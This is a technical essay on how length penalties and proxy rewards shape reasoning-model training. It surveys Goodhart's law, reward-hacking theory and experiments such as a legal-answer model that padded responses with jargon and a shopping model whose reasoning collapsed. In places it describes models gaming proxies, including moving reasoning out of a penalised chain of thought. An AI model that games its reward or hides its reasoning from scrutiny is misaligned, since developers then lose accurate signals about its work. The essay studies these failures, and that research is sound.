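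Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Wrong answers and long chains of thought are probably correlated partly because hard problems produce both, and forcing the chain to be shorter doesn't make the problem any easier.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. The closest parallel is how Graves's networks got around the penalty on expected repetitions. A reasoning model could similarly get around a penalty on its chain of thought by moving its work into a final answer that isn't penalized.

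### When a proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a developer could rule out all such failures in advance. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

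Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives some plans the same score when the owner prefers one of them, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

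Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 1 point of true reward but 0 on the proxy, while one that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 on both. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy.

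The result applies to language models because they sample each token at random. If a developer values explanation at all, a reward of correctness minus tokens will rank some pair of possible models in the wrong order. For a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be the one the developer chose.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A tiny reversal between two policies counts, even if training would never reach either of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below that policy's. In the two-task example, training with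 the charge produces the same final model, with a value of 0.67, from either starting point. If training starts from the very wasteful model, the value rises from 0.53, so it isn't reward hacking, even though the explanation disappears. If training starts from the mildly wasteful model, the value falls from 0.72, so it is reward hacking.

### Why moderate optimisation can help first

A model partway through training can be better than both the first and the last, so comparing only those two can miss it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward often rises before it falls. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves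 the policy roughly in the proxy reward's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a side of the solid, training can only move it along that side, and the direction that then raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward.

A simplified length penalty shows the same pattern. Suppose that a response contains 1,000 tokens of repetition and 600 of checking, and measure everything in units of one token's cost. Deleting a token of repetition gains 1 unit under both the training reward and the developer's true objective. Deleting a token of checking also saves 1 unit, but it loses accuracy worth 0.7 units and reassurance worth another 1.3. The training reward includes only the accuracy, so the deletion raises it by 0.3 while lowering the true value by 1. The steepest path removes three tokens of checking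 for every ten of repetition:

| Stage | Repetition left | Checking left | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| No repetition left | 0 | 300 | +700 |
| No checking left | 0 | 0 | +400 |

Once the policy has removed all the repetition from its output, it can increase the training reward only by checking its work less.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such drops occur in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated ones, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models, but it does show that an imperfect proxy often causes no such drop.

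They also derived a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below its steepest possible gain multiplied by the sine of that angle. In the example above, the angle is about 62 degrees, so the threshold is 88% of the steepest gain. Once the repetition has gone, the gain drops to 29%, and the rule stops training exactly at the peak. A developer who believed the angle was under 17 degrees would set the threshold too low and train past the peak.

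In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It is cautious because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the assumed angle could start to fall, even one that doesn't match what the developer wants.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models in 2022, before developers commonly trained reasoning models with length penalties. They studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised GPT-3-series language models against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

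The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The constant α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation, and β reflects how fast the proxy fails. On this curve the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting value about 2.7 times further out. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. That gave R(d) = d(α − βd), which returns to the start at twice the distance of the peak.

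Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage. The size of the language model being trained mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, by contrast, the larger models found a worse exploit. Penalizing the divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

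These constants don't carry over to a length penalty, because a token count stays exact on unfamiliar text, where a learned reward model's scores become unreliable. The token count is still an imperfect measure of waste, and a larger counter wouldn't fix that.

### A reward for looking like a lawyer

A more recent experiment left correctness out of the reward entirely. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to answer legal questions. They rewarded responses for the number of citations, the density of legal jargon, and length. Because this proxy favoured long responses, the experiment is evidence for Goodhart's law in general but doesn't show the effect of penalising token use.

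During training, the proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. On 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks, accuracy fell from 50% (chance level) to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses ending with the required "Yes" or "No" line fell from 90% to 10.9%.

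The reason seems to be competition for space. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit. The average response grew from 107 words to 193, filling the available space and leaving no room for an answer at the end. This is the multitask problem with a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Sahoo and Shenk could not determine whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, because they did not test it with a higher limit. They also used only one model and one random seed.

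On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, within the first tenth of the run. Stopping training early offers little protection when the proxy omits what matters most, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's third theorem would predict.

A small reward for correctness might not have solved the problem. By Sahoo and Shenk's calculation, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0. The reward for a correct answer would have to exceed about 2 points for the short response to compete. A length penalty favours short responses instead, but the arithmetic is similar. A term that rewards explanation changes the best behaviour only if it adds more to the score than the penalty on the extra tokens subtracts.

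### The size of the loss

None of these theories can predict how much a model will lose under a given penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first two theorems describe the end point of optimization, but developers stop training before reaching it. Skalse and colleagues prove only that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires the angle between the proxy and an objective that nobody has written down. Gao and colleagues could fit α and β because they had a gold score to compare with.

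The loss of 0.134 in the two-task example depends on the value assumed for explanation. Doubling that value would lengthen the ideal explanation to about 600 tokens and raise the loss to 0.32, with the same length penalty and the same trained model. The penalty alone doesn't determine how quickly the loss occurs either. If a model explained its work in exactly the same way every time, GRPO would have no shorter explanation to reinforce. Only measurements on trained models can show how much checking or completeness a given penalty removes, and whether readers can still tell from the shortened chain of thought what led to the answer.

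## Length penalties: the formulas and their measured effects

The formula of a length penalty, unlike its weight, determines whether the penalty applies to wrong answers and what counts as long. Three formulas with fixed weights show the main choices.

### Three ways to charge for length

Lee and colleagues tested the simplest length penalty. For every response, whether or not the answer is correct, it subtracts a weight times the share of the maximum length that the response used.

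The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a relative penalty for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in 2025. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out the formula and train other models with it. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of responses and finds the shortest length, ℓ_min, and the longest, ℓ_max. A response of length ℓ then gets a length score:

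λ = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

The score runs from 0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. With a weight of β, the rewards are:

correct answer: 1 + βλ

wrong answer: β × min(0, λ)

The minimum in the second line means that a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't earn any for being short.

Arora and Zanette multiply the reward for a correct answer instead of subtracting from it:

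reward = c × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (ℓ − mean) / std

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct responses to the same prompt, so z is the number of standard deviations a response lies above or below their mean length. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), maps z to a value between 0 and 1, so a correct answer keeps at least 1 − α of its reward however long it is.

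The table shows scores for the four responses from the first section under each formula, using a weight of 0.3 and a maximum length of 8,000 tokens.

| Response | Tokens | Charge on every response | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2,000 | 0.925 | 1.150 | 0.919 |
| Correct, long | 6,000 | 0.775 | 0.850 | 0.781 |
| Wrong, short | 2,000 | −0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | 6,000 | −0.225 | −0.150 | 0 |

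All three formulas rank both correct answers above both wrong ones and prefer the shorter correct answer. They score wrong answers differently, which matters most when a problem is so hard that the whole group fails. Arora and Zanette's formula then gives every response zero, so the model learns nothing about length. The formula that penalises length in every response still rewards the shortest failure, which teaches the model to give shorter wrong answers. The Kimi formula is between the two. It treats all wrong answers in the shorter half of the length range alike but penalises those in the longer half. The halfway point moves down as responses get shorter, so a model that keeps failing a problem is still under some pressure to shorten its responses.

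The formulas also differ in how much they penalize each extra token. Suppose the lengths in the table were 3,900 and 4,100 tokens instead of 2,000 and 6,000. The penalty on every response would separate the two correct answers by only 0.0075. The other two formulas would still separate them by 0.30 and 0.139, because both measure length against the rest of the group, so their penalty per extra token would be 20 times as large as in the original group. A developer can't read the weight in a relative formula as the value of a saved token, since that value changes between prompts and between training steps.

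A single very long response can also weaken the Kimi penalty. If the long wrong answer were 32,000 tokens, the wider range of lengths would shrink the gap between the two correct answers from 0.30 to 0.04. Arora and Zanette's formula ignores the lengths of wrong answers, so the gap would not change.

The Kimi formula can shorten reasoning a great deal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used it to train three open-weight models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, then gave them unrelated tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes from patient records. The average chain of thought became 75% shorter in Qwen3-4B and 65% shorter in Qwen3-8B.

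### A proof that accuracy survives

Arora and Zanette proved that under ideal conditions their penalty costs no accuracy at all. The proof treats the model as a table that lists, for each prompt, a probability for every possible response. It makes two assumptions:

- For every prompt, at least one possible response is correct.
- Some setting of the model's parameters produces any table of probabilities one cares to write down.

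A wrong response earns 0 and a correct one earns at least 1 − α, which is more than 0. Moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one raises the expected reward, so the best model, meaning the one with the highest expected reward, never answers wrongly. The shortest correct response earns the most. Moving probability to it from a longer correct response also raises the expected reward, so the best model always gives the shortest correct response.

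(The published proof makes the second comparison with any correct response that is shorter than the model's average. That version can fail, because a shorter average length doesn't guarantee a smaller average penalty when the penalty isn't proportional to length. Comparing with the shortest correct response repairs it.)

The theorem is true, but it gives no reason to prefer the correct-only penalty. The same two steps work for a penalty on every response at a weight of 0.3, since that also ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The shortest correct response to a mathematics problem is usually the bare answer, so the ideal model in the proof does no reasoning and just prints the right number it has stored for each prompt.

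A real model reasons because it doesn't know beforehand which short response is the correct one. What training can adjust is closer to a habit, like the careful and hasty ones in the first section, and each habit succeeds only some of the time. The first step of the proof then breaks down, because the model can't move probability from wrong responses to correct ones without also writing more. Suppose that the hasty habit takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, while the careful one takes 6,000 and succeeds 70% of the time. With the rewards in the table, the hasty habit earns 0.60 × 0.919 = 0.552 and the careful one earns 0.70 × 0.781 = 0.546. Training favours the hasty habit and gives up ten points of accuracy. (For the same reason, the correct-only charge in the accuracy-curve example left the hardest problem at 21%.)

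The proof also treats the penalty as a fixed function of length. Arora and Zanette point out that the penalty changes during training, because the mean and standard deviation come from the model's latest responses. If a model halves the length of its responses, the average halves too, and the next round of training again favours responses shorter than the new average. If the model reached the optimum in the proof, all its responses to a prompt would have the same length, so the standard deviation would be zero and z would be zero divided by zero.

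### What the penalty did to a 7-billion-parameter model

Arora and Zanette started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight reasoning model, and trained it for only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The results quoted in the first section come from the paper's first version. The revision of May 2025 averages three training runs for each weight and is less flattering: for the same 16% saving on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy falls by 3.3 points instead of rising slightly. The revised results on three sets of problems, from hardest to easiest, are:

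| Weight (α) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% |
| 0 | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% |
| 0.1 | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 528 tokens, 90.3% |
| 0.2 | 9,410 tokens, 52.3% | 2,121 tokens, 89.1% | 263 tokens, 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% | 133 tokens, 83.6% |

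With a penalty weight of 0.2, the model used 27% fewer tokens on AIME and lost 4 points of accuracy. On GSM8K, it used 83% fewer tokens and lost 4.8 points. The penalty caused only part of the AIME loss, because the same training with a weight of zero lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. That training also shortened responses, due to a length bias in the training software. The GSM8K result is more reliable, because AIME has only 30 questions and runs with the same weight differed by a point or more. On GSM8K, training without a penalty slightly raised accuracy, so the penalty accounts for the whole loss.

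The penalty did at least as much damage on easy problems as on hard ones. In relative terms, the error rate rose by 60% on GSM8K (from 8.0% to 12.8%), by about the same on MATH500, and by 9% on AIME. A fixed penalty per token should do the most damage on hard problems, but this one was scaled to each prompt's usual length, which probably explains the difference. Arora and Zanette found that the original model's response lengths for the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 36% of the average length on GSM8K and 25% on AIME, or very roughly 550 and 3,300 tokens. Shortening a response by one standard deviation earns the same reward on both benchmarks, so the penalty per token was about six times as large on GSM8K as on AIME.

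The formula therefore protects long reasoning on hard problems, as its designers intended. With a weight of 0.2, training would stop shortening responses at about 92% accuracy on every problem, regardless of difficulty, if accuracy followed the curve from the second section and the standard deviation stayed at a quarter of the average length.

Solutions to easy problems also had more room to be shortened. The shortest sampled solution was on average 44% shorter than the mean on GSM8K, the easier benchmark, and 26% shorter on AIME, so training on easy problems already had some much shorter solutions to reinforce.

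In the GSM8K column, training seems to have removed the least useful tokens first. The model trained at a weight of 0.1 used 1,019 fewer tokens per problem than the original and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, or 0.17 points per 100 tokens saved. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 saved another 265 tokens, with a loss of 1.2 points per 100. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 saved 130 more, with a loss of 2.8 points per 100, about 17 times the first rate. A developer who can put a value on a correct answer could use these rates to choose a weight.

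Some of the accuracy loss at a penalty weight of 0.4 may come from how quickly responses shortened rather than from the penalty itself. In the first version of their paper, Arora and Zanette noted that this weight cut response lengths very rapidly and suggested that the model probably had no time to adapt. If so, reaching the same length more slowly would preserve more accuracy.

Length penalties seem to reduce accuracy more in smaller models. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty weight of 0.4 lowered its accuracy on logical deduction puzzles from 45.0% to 24.1%, though the training data contained no such puzzles. Training without a penalty also lowered the score, to 39.0% on average with wide variation between runs, so the penalty was responsible for perhaps 15 of the 21 points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost about 5 points on the same puzzles.

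One of the paper's comparisons helps show what the penalty contributes. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each training problem from the original 7-billion-parameter model, then trained the model to imitate the shortest correct one. Its accuracy on AIME dropped from 56.3% to 18.3%. Some of the shortest correct solutions were probably lucky guesses, and training only on successes gives the model no information about how often similarly rushed solutions fail. Reinforcement learning includes the failures, which may be why it did much less harm.

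In the other comparison, which involved no training, the researchers stopped the original model at a token limit and marked unfinished responses as wrong. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model averaged 10,467 tokens on AIME and scored 54.3%. Its responses were slightly shorter and its accuracy slightly higher than those of the model trained at a weight of 0.1, so the mild penalty had no advantage over the cutoff on AIME. On GSM8K, the penalty saved two thirds of the tokens, while the cutoff saved almost none because few responses came near the limit.

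### Whether fewer checks mean less waste or lower quality

Much of the reasoning that length penalties remove is checking. When Arora and Zanette asked the original model for 1 + 1, it reached 2 almost at once. It then confirmed the result with apples, blocks, fingers and a number line, and considered binary and Boolean arithmetic, the Peano axioms, Roman numerals and Euclid, none of which was needed for such a simple sum. The model trained with a penalty weight of 0.4 identified the two numbers, added them and stopped.

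The accuracy figures don't fully support Arora and Zanette's general conclusion, on their project page, that the trained models recognise when they have found the correct answer and stop there. A model that stopped only after finding the right answer would lose no accuracy, but the GSM8K score fell by 4.8 points at a weight of 0.2. Some of the missing tokens, whether checks or parts of the calculation, must have been needed to reach the right answer.

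*ShorterBetter* (Yi et al., 2025) reports a better outcome from the same two starting models. The method cut output lengths by 50% to 80% while maintaining accuracy, both on tasks like those in training and on others. Yi et al. also found less repetition, less "excessive self-verification" and less exploration of alternatives in the reasoning. Calling the self-verification "excessive" is a judgement, but the steady accuracy supports it, at least for checks meant only to get the final answer right.

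The value of a check depends on how many came before it, so a count of checks can't show how much accuracy a model loses by making fewer. Suppose a model's first draft is wrong 16% of the time and each check catches half of the remaining errors. One check leaves 8% wrong, two leave 4%, and five leave 0.5%. The first check lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points, and the fifth lowers it by half a point. If the later checks repeat the first one's method, they will tend to miss the same errors and may catch nothing new. Going from five checks to two could therefore raise the error rate by 3.5 points or leave it unchanged.

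Where the checks disappear also matters. The average number of checks can fall because the model has stopped verifying easy problems like 1 + 1, or because it verifies every problem a little less, including those where it often makes mistakes. To tell these cases apart, a developer could record how often a check changes the original model's answer on each problem, then see whether the checks that remain after training are on the problems where that happened often.

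In *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, Khullar and Panda find that backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, can help the model reach the correct answer. They also find that the written reasoning is still longer than the task requires.

### A charge that looked good before it failed

The clearest measured failure of a length penalty applied to every response comes from a shopping application. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reads a shopper's recent clicks, favourites and purchases and predicts the shopper's next search. A prediction can't simply be marked right or wrong, because someone who has just bought a phone might plausibly search for several things. The RecGPT-Mobile team therefore scored quality by combining agreement with the shopper's actual search, support in the shopper's behaviour, and the judgement of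 a separate language model that didn't see how long the reasoning was.

Every training run started from the same model, which scored 65.5% and wrote a median of 52 tokens of reasoning. Training on quality alone raised the score to 73.2% and the median to 62 tokens. A second run added a fixed charge for length on every response, whatever its quality:

| Stage | Quality | Median reasoning | Share of responses with written reasoning |
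|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5% | 52 tokens | 92.0% |
| With the charge, early in training | 72.8% | 6 tokens | 72.0% |
| With the charge, end of training | 64.8% | 0 tokens | 0.2% |

Early in training, the model with the length penalty scored within half a point of the one trained on quality alone and used about a tenth of the reasoning. As training continued, its written reasoning almost disappeared, and its quality ended below the starting level. Outright failures, such as unreadable output or products that nothing in the shopper's history supported, rose to 10.5% of responses, compared with 3.6% after training on quality alone.

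The final model still wrote well, scoring 0.806 for expression against 0.764 for the model trained on quality alone. But it scored 0.388 against 0.762 for grounding in the shopper's behaviour, and 0.398 against 0.744 for logic. It had learned to produce phrases that read like search queries but had little to do with the shopper, so a developer who checked a few outputs for fluency would not have noticed the problem.

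The end state may not have earned more reward than the early stage. Between the two, quality fell by 8 points while median length fell by only 6 tokens. If the medians are a fair guide to the averages, the end state could earn more reward only with a penalty above 0.013 per token. At that rate, the deduction for the starting model's 52 tokens would have been 0.69, more than its average quality score of 0.655. Unless the team set a penalty that large, the model had passed the point where further shortening increased the reward, and training failed to bring it back. That fits the team's explanation that continued pressure removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to stay accurate without it. It also means that choosing a better penalty might not have been enough to prevent the loss of quality.

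For part of the run, the model's reasoning had shrunk to a single token, so the model might have compressed its thinking into one symbol. When the team deleted the token, quality fell by 11 points, but when they replaced it with a token shuffled in from elsewhere, quality changed by only 0.2 points, so the token's content made almost no difference. The token apparently worked as a marker between reading the input and writing the answer, and deleting it disrupted the format the model had learned.

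In a third run, the team penalized length only when a response met a quality threshold, and only for tokens above a fixed budget. Quality recovered to 74.0%, with a median of 42 tokens, and 97.4% of responses contained written reasoning. The team considers the quality threshold the essential safeguard. But the budget would also have prevented the slide to zero tokens, because responses already under budget gain nothing by getting shorter. This run introduced both changes together, so it shows that the combination works but doesn't separate their effects.

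After several more changes to the reward, the team's best model reached 78.6% quality at a median of 14 tokens, and 98.5% of its responses still contained reasoning, so short reasoning was not the cause of the failure.

### Why some shortening raises accuracy

Since 14 tokens of reasoning can beat 62, longer reasoning isn't always better. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this more broadly. The researchers trained several base models with several methods of controlling length. In both mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with output length up to an intermediate point and then declined. When a model's outputs are longer than that, shortening them can also make them more accurate, so a penalty that brings them back to the peak doesn't harm accuracy.

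The study also explains part of the decline by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. Sample accuracy is the chance that a single response is correct. Mode accuracy usually means whether the model's most common answer across many responses to the same question is correct. Mode accuracy kept improving as responses got longer, even where sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall.

An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model answers two problems ten times each. With short reasoning, it gets the first problem right nine times. It gets the second right four times and gives the same wrong answer the other six. Its sample accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and its mode accuracy is 50%, because its most common answer to the second problem is wrong. With long reasoning, it gets the first problem right six times and the second five times, and its wrong answers are all different. Sample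 accuracy falls to 55%, but mode accuracy rises to 100%, because the most common answer is now correct on both problems.

On this account, longer reasoning improves the model's most common answer but makes individual responses vary more around it. Shortening the reasoning reduces that variation, which improves accuracy for a developer who generates one response per question. A developer who generates many responses and takes a vote would lose accuracy, because voting already compensates for the variation and shortening makes the most common answer worse. Voting multiplies the number of tokens used, though, so few developers who want to save tokens will choose it unless errors have very serious consequences.

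RecGPT-Mobile found a similar peak when varying what the reasoning contained. The researchers gave a model prepared reasoning to read before it predicted a search, then measured the overlap between the predicted and real searches. The overlap score was 0.228 with no reasoning, 0.315 with a short passage that picked out the relevant evidence, and 0.310 with a full five-stage analysis. When they deleted one stage at a time from the full analysis, removing the evidence lowered the score most, while removing the list of possible intentions barely changed it.

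The benefit also varied with the shopper. The full analysis raised the overlap by only 0.023 when recent behaviour pointed directly to the next search, but by 0.087 when it suggested several intentions. The best length therefore probably differs from one request to the next.

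## How the training algorithm changes the effective price

The effective price of a token is how strongly an update favours a response for each token it saves. The training algorithm can change this price as much as the penalty formula does. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it calculates advantages, which can magnify a tiny length penalty until it influences the update as much as the reward for a correct answer.

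### When every response is correct

Arora and Zanette worked out the clearest case. Suppose that every response to a prompt is correct, so that only length separates the rewards, and that the rewards fall evenly between 1 − α and 1, where α is the weight. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response has a reward of 1, so its advantage is:

(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = √12/2 = √3 ≈ 1.73

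The longest response gets an advantage of −1.73. The penalty weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so weights of 0.4 and 0.0004 produce the same advantages.

The weight cancels for any pattern of lengths, not just an even spread, because doubling the weight doubles both the gaps between the rewards and their standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

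If the group contains wrong answers, the gap between right and wrong accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the weight still largely determines how strong the length penalty is. The table gives the difference in advantage between the shortest and the longest correct response in a group of 16. Wrong answers score 0, and the correct ones are again evenly spread between 1 − α and 1.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.4 |
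|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| 16 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

At a length penalty weight of 0.05, the pressure for brevity is about 15 times as strong when all 16 answers in a group are correct as when 15 are. An all-correct group would have no effect on the model without a length penalty, but with one it produces a full-strength update based only on length. Such groups are common on easy problems. A model that succeeds 95% of the time gets all 16 right in 44% of groups, while one that succeeds 70% of the time does so in 0.3%. GRPO therefore tends to penalize length most on the problems that the model finds easiest.

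Arora and Zanette left the division out of their own training for this reason. Without it, a weight of 0.05 had a mild effect. In the first version of their results, their 7-billion-parameter model used 19% fewer tokens on MATH500 and lost one point of accuracy. When they restored the division at the same weight, length fell rapidly and accuracy on the training problems fell sharply. They concluded that the model could not adapt to such a large cut in length. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes a later experiment with their penalty that also omits the division.

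Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report test results that fit this account. They trained models with Arora and Zanette's penalty for 800 steps, apparently with GRPO's division left in:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 5,788 tokens, 87.2% | 12,885 tokens, 41.0% |
| Weight 0.01 | 1,349 tokens, 76.0% | 9,544 tokens, 41.4% |
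| Weight 0.2 | 1,265 tokens, 60.5% | 10,412 tokens, 41.3% |

Increasing the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.2 made almost no difference to length on MATH500, but accuracy there was 15 points lower at the higher weight. The penalty did damage only on the easier benchmark, where all-correct groups should be most common.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) proposes penalising long responses more mildly, to leave room for reasoning on difficult questions. GRPO would undo this when every response in a group is correct, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones.

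### Prices at a weight of zero

GRPO can favour short answers even without a length penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes a form of GRPO that divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. If two correct responses have the same advantage, each token in a 2,000-token response gets three times the weight of a token in a 6,000-token one. If both responses are wrong, each token in the longer one is penalised only a third as much. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO left wrong responses much longer than correct ones. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token counts equally.

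This length bias shortened responses in Arora and Zanette's runs even when the length penalty had a weight of zero. With the division removed from the software, responses stayed the same length.

A limit on response length has a similar effect. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues used standard GRPO with no length term, but set a much shorter response limit than in the model's earlier training. The model's reasoning became substantially shorter, and training became increasingly unstable. A response that is cut off before it answers usually scores zero, so the limit acts as a length penalty even though the reward doesn't include one.

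### Collapse in a small reasoning model

Lee and colleagues compared 11 rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. The model initially scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used an average of 5,553 tokens. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reasoning on MATH-500 fell below about 500 tokens and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps.

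Five of the runs gave correct answers the same bonus for brevity, 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L). They differed only in their random seed and in the weight, β, of a second length term that applied to wrong answers:

| Step | β = 0, stable seed | β = 0, other seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
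| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed and ended between 62% and 66%. Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous term of this kind, however small, leads to collapse if training goes on long enough. Leaving the term out didn't always help. One seed without it ended at 84.4%, but the other ended at 59.6%, below all three runs with the term.

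Even the stable run degraded more than its MATH-500 score shows. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2%. Its MATH-500 accuracy also dropped by 3.4 points in the last 200 steps, so it might have collapsed too if training had continued.

As in the RecGPT run, training went well before the trouble began. At step 400, the run with β = 0.01 had cut tokens by 48% and lost one point of accuracy, so stopping there would have produced a useful model. Lee and colleagues also found a possible warning sign. The share of prompts whose responses all earned the same reward passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

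### Checking the explanation

Lee and colleagues argue that GRPO pulls the model towards writing nothing because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When all the responses in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term. As the lengths become more alike, the standard deviation approaches zero and, by their account, the advantages grow without limit.

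The paper's proof, which covers a group of two, doesn't show this. The mean of two rewards lies halfway between them, and their standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap is. The appendix gets an infinite result by shrinking the standard deviation while holding the difference in length fixed, which is impossible because the standard deviation comes from that difference. Even in a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

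However, the price per token can grow without limit. A gap of 2 between the advantages of two responses amounts to 0.001 per token if their lengths differ by 2,000 tokens, and 0.1 per token if they differ by 20. So the pressure to shorten doesn't fade as the lengths converge. Part of the argument therefore holds, but this is the same cancellation that Arora and Zanette found, and it applies equally to groups where every answer is correct.

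The theory also seems to have the wrong sign for most of the runs it is meant to explain. It assumes that a wrong answer of length ℓ scores −βℓ, so longer wrong answers score lower, but the formula given for the runs in the table is −β × (1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length. With β at 0.1 and L at 8,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens scores −0.075 and one of 6,000 scores −0.025, so the longer one scores higher. The same formula appears in the main text and in the appendix's list of exact formulas, while the appendix's proof assumes that the reward falls with length. We could tell which is right only by checking the training code.

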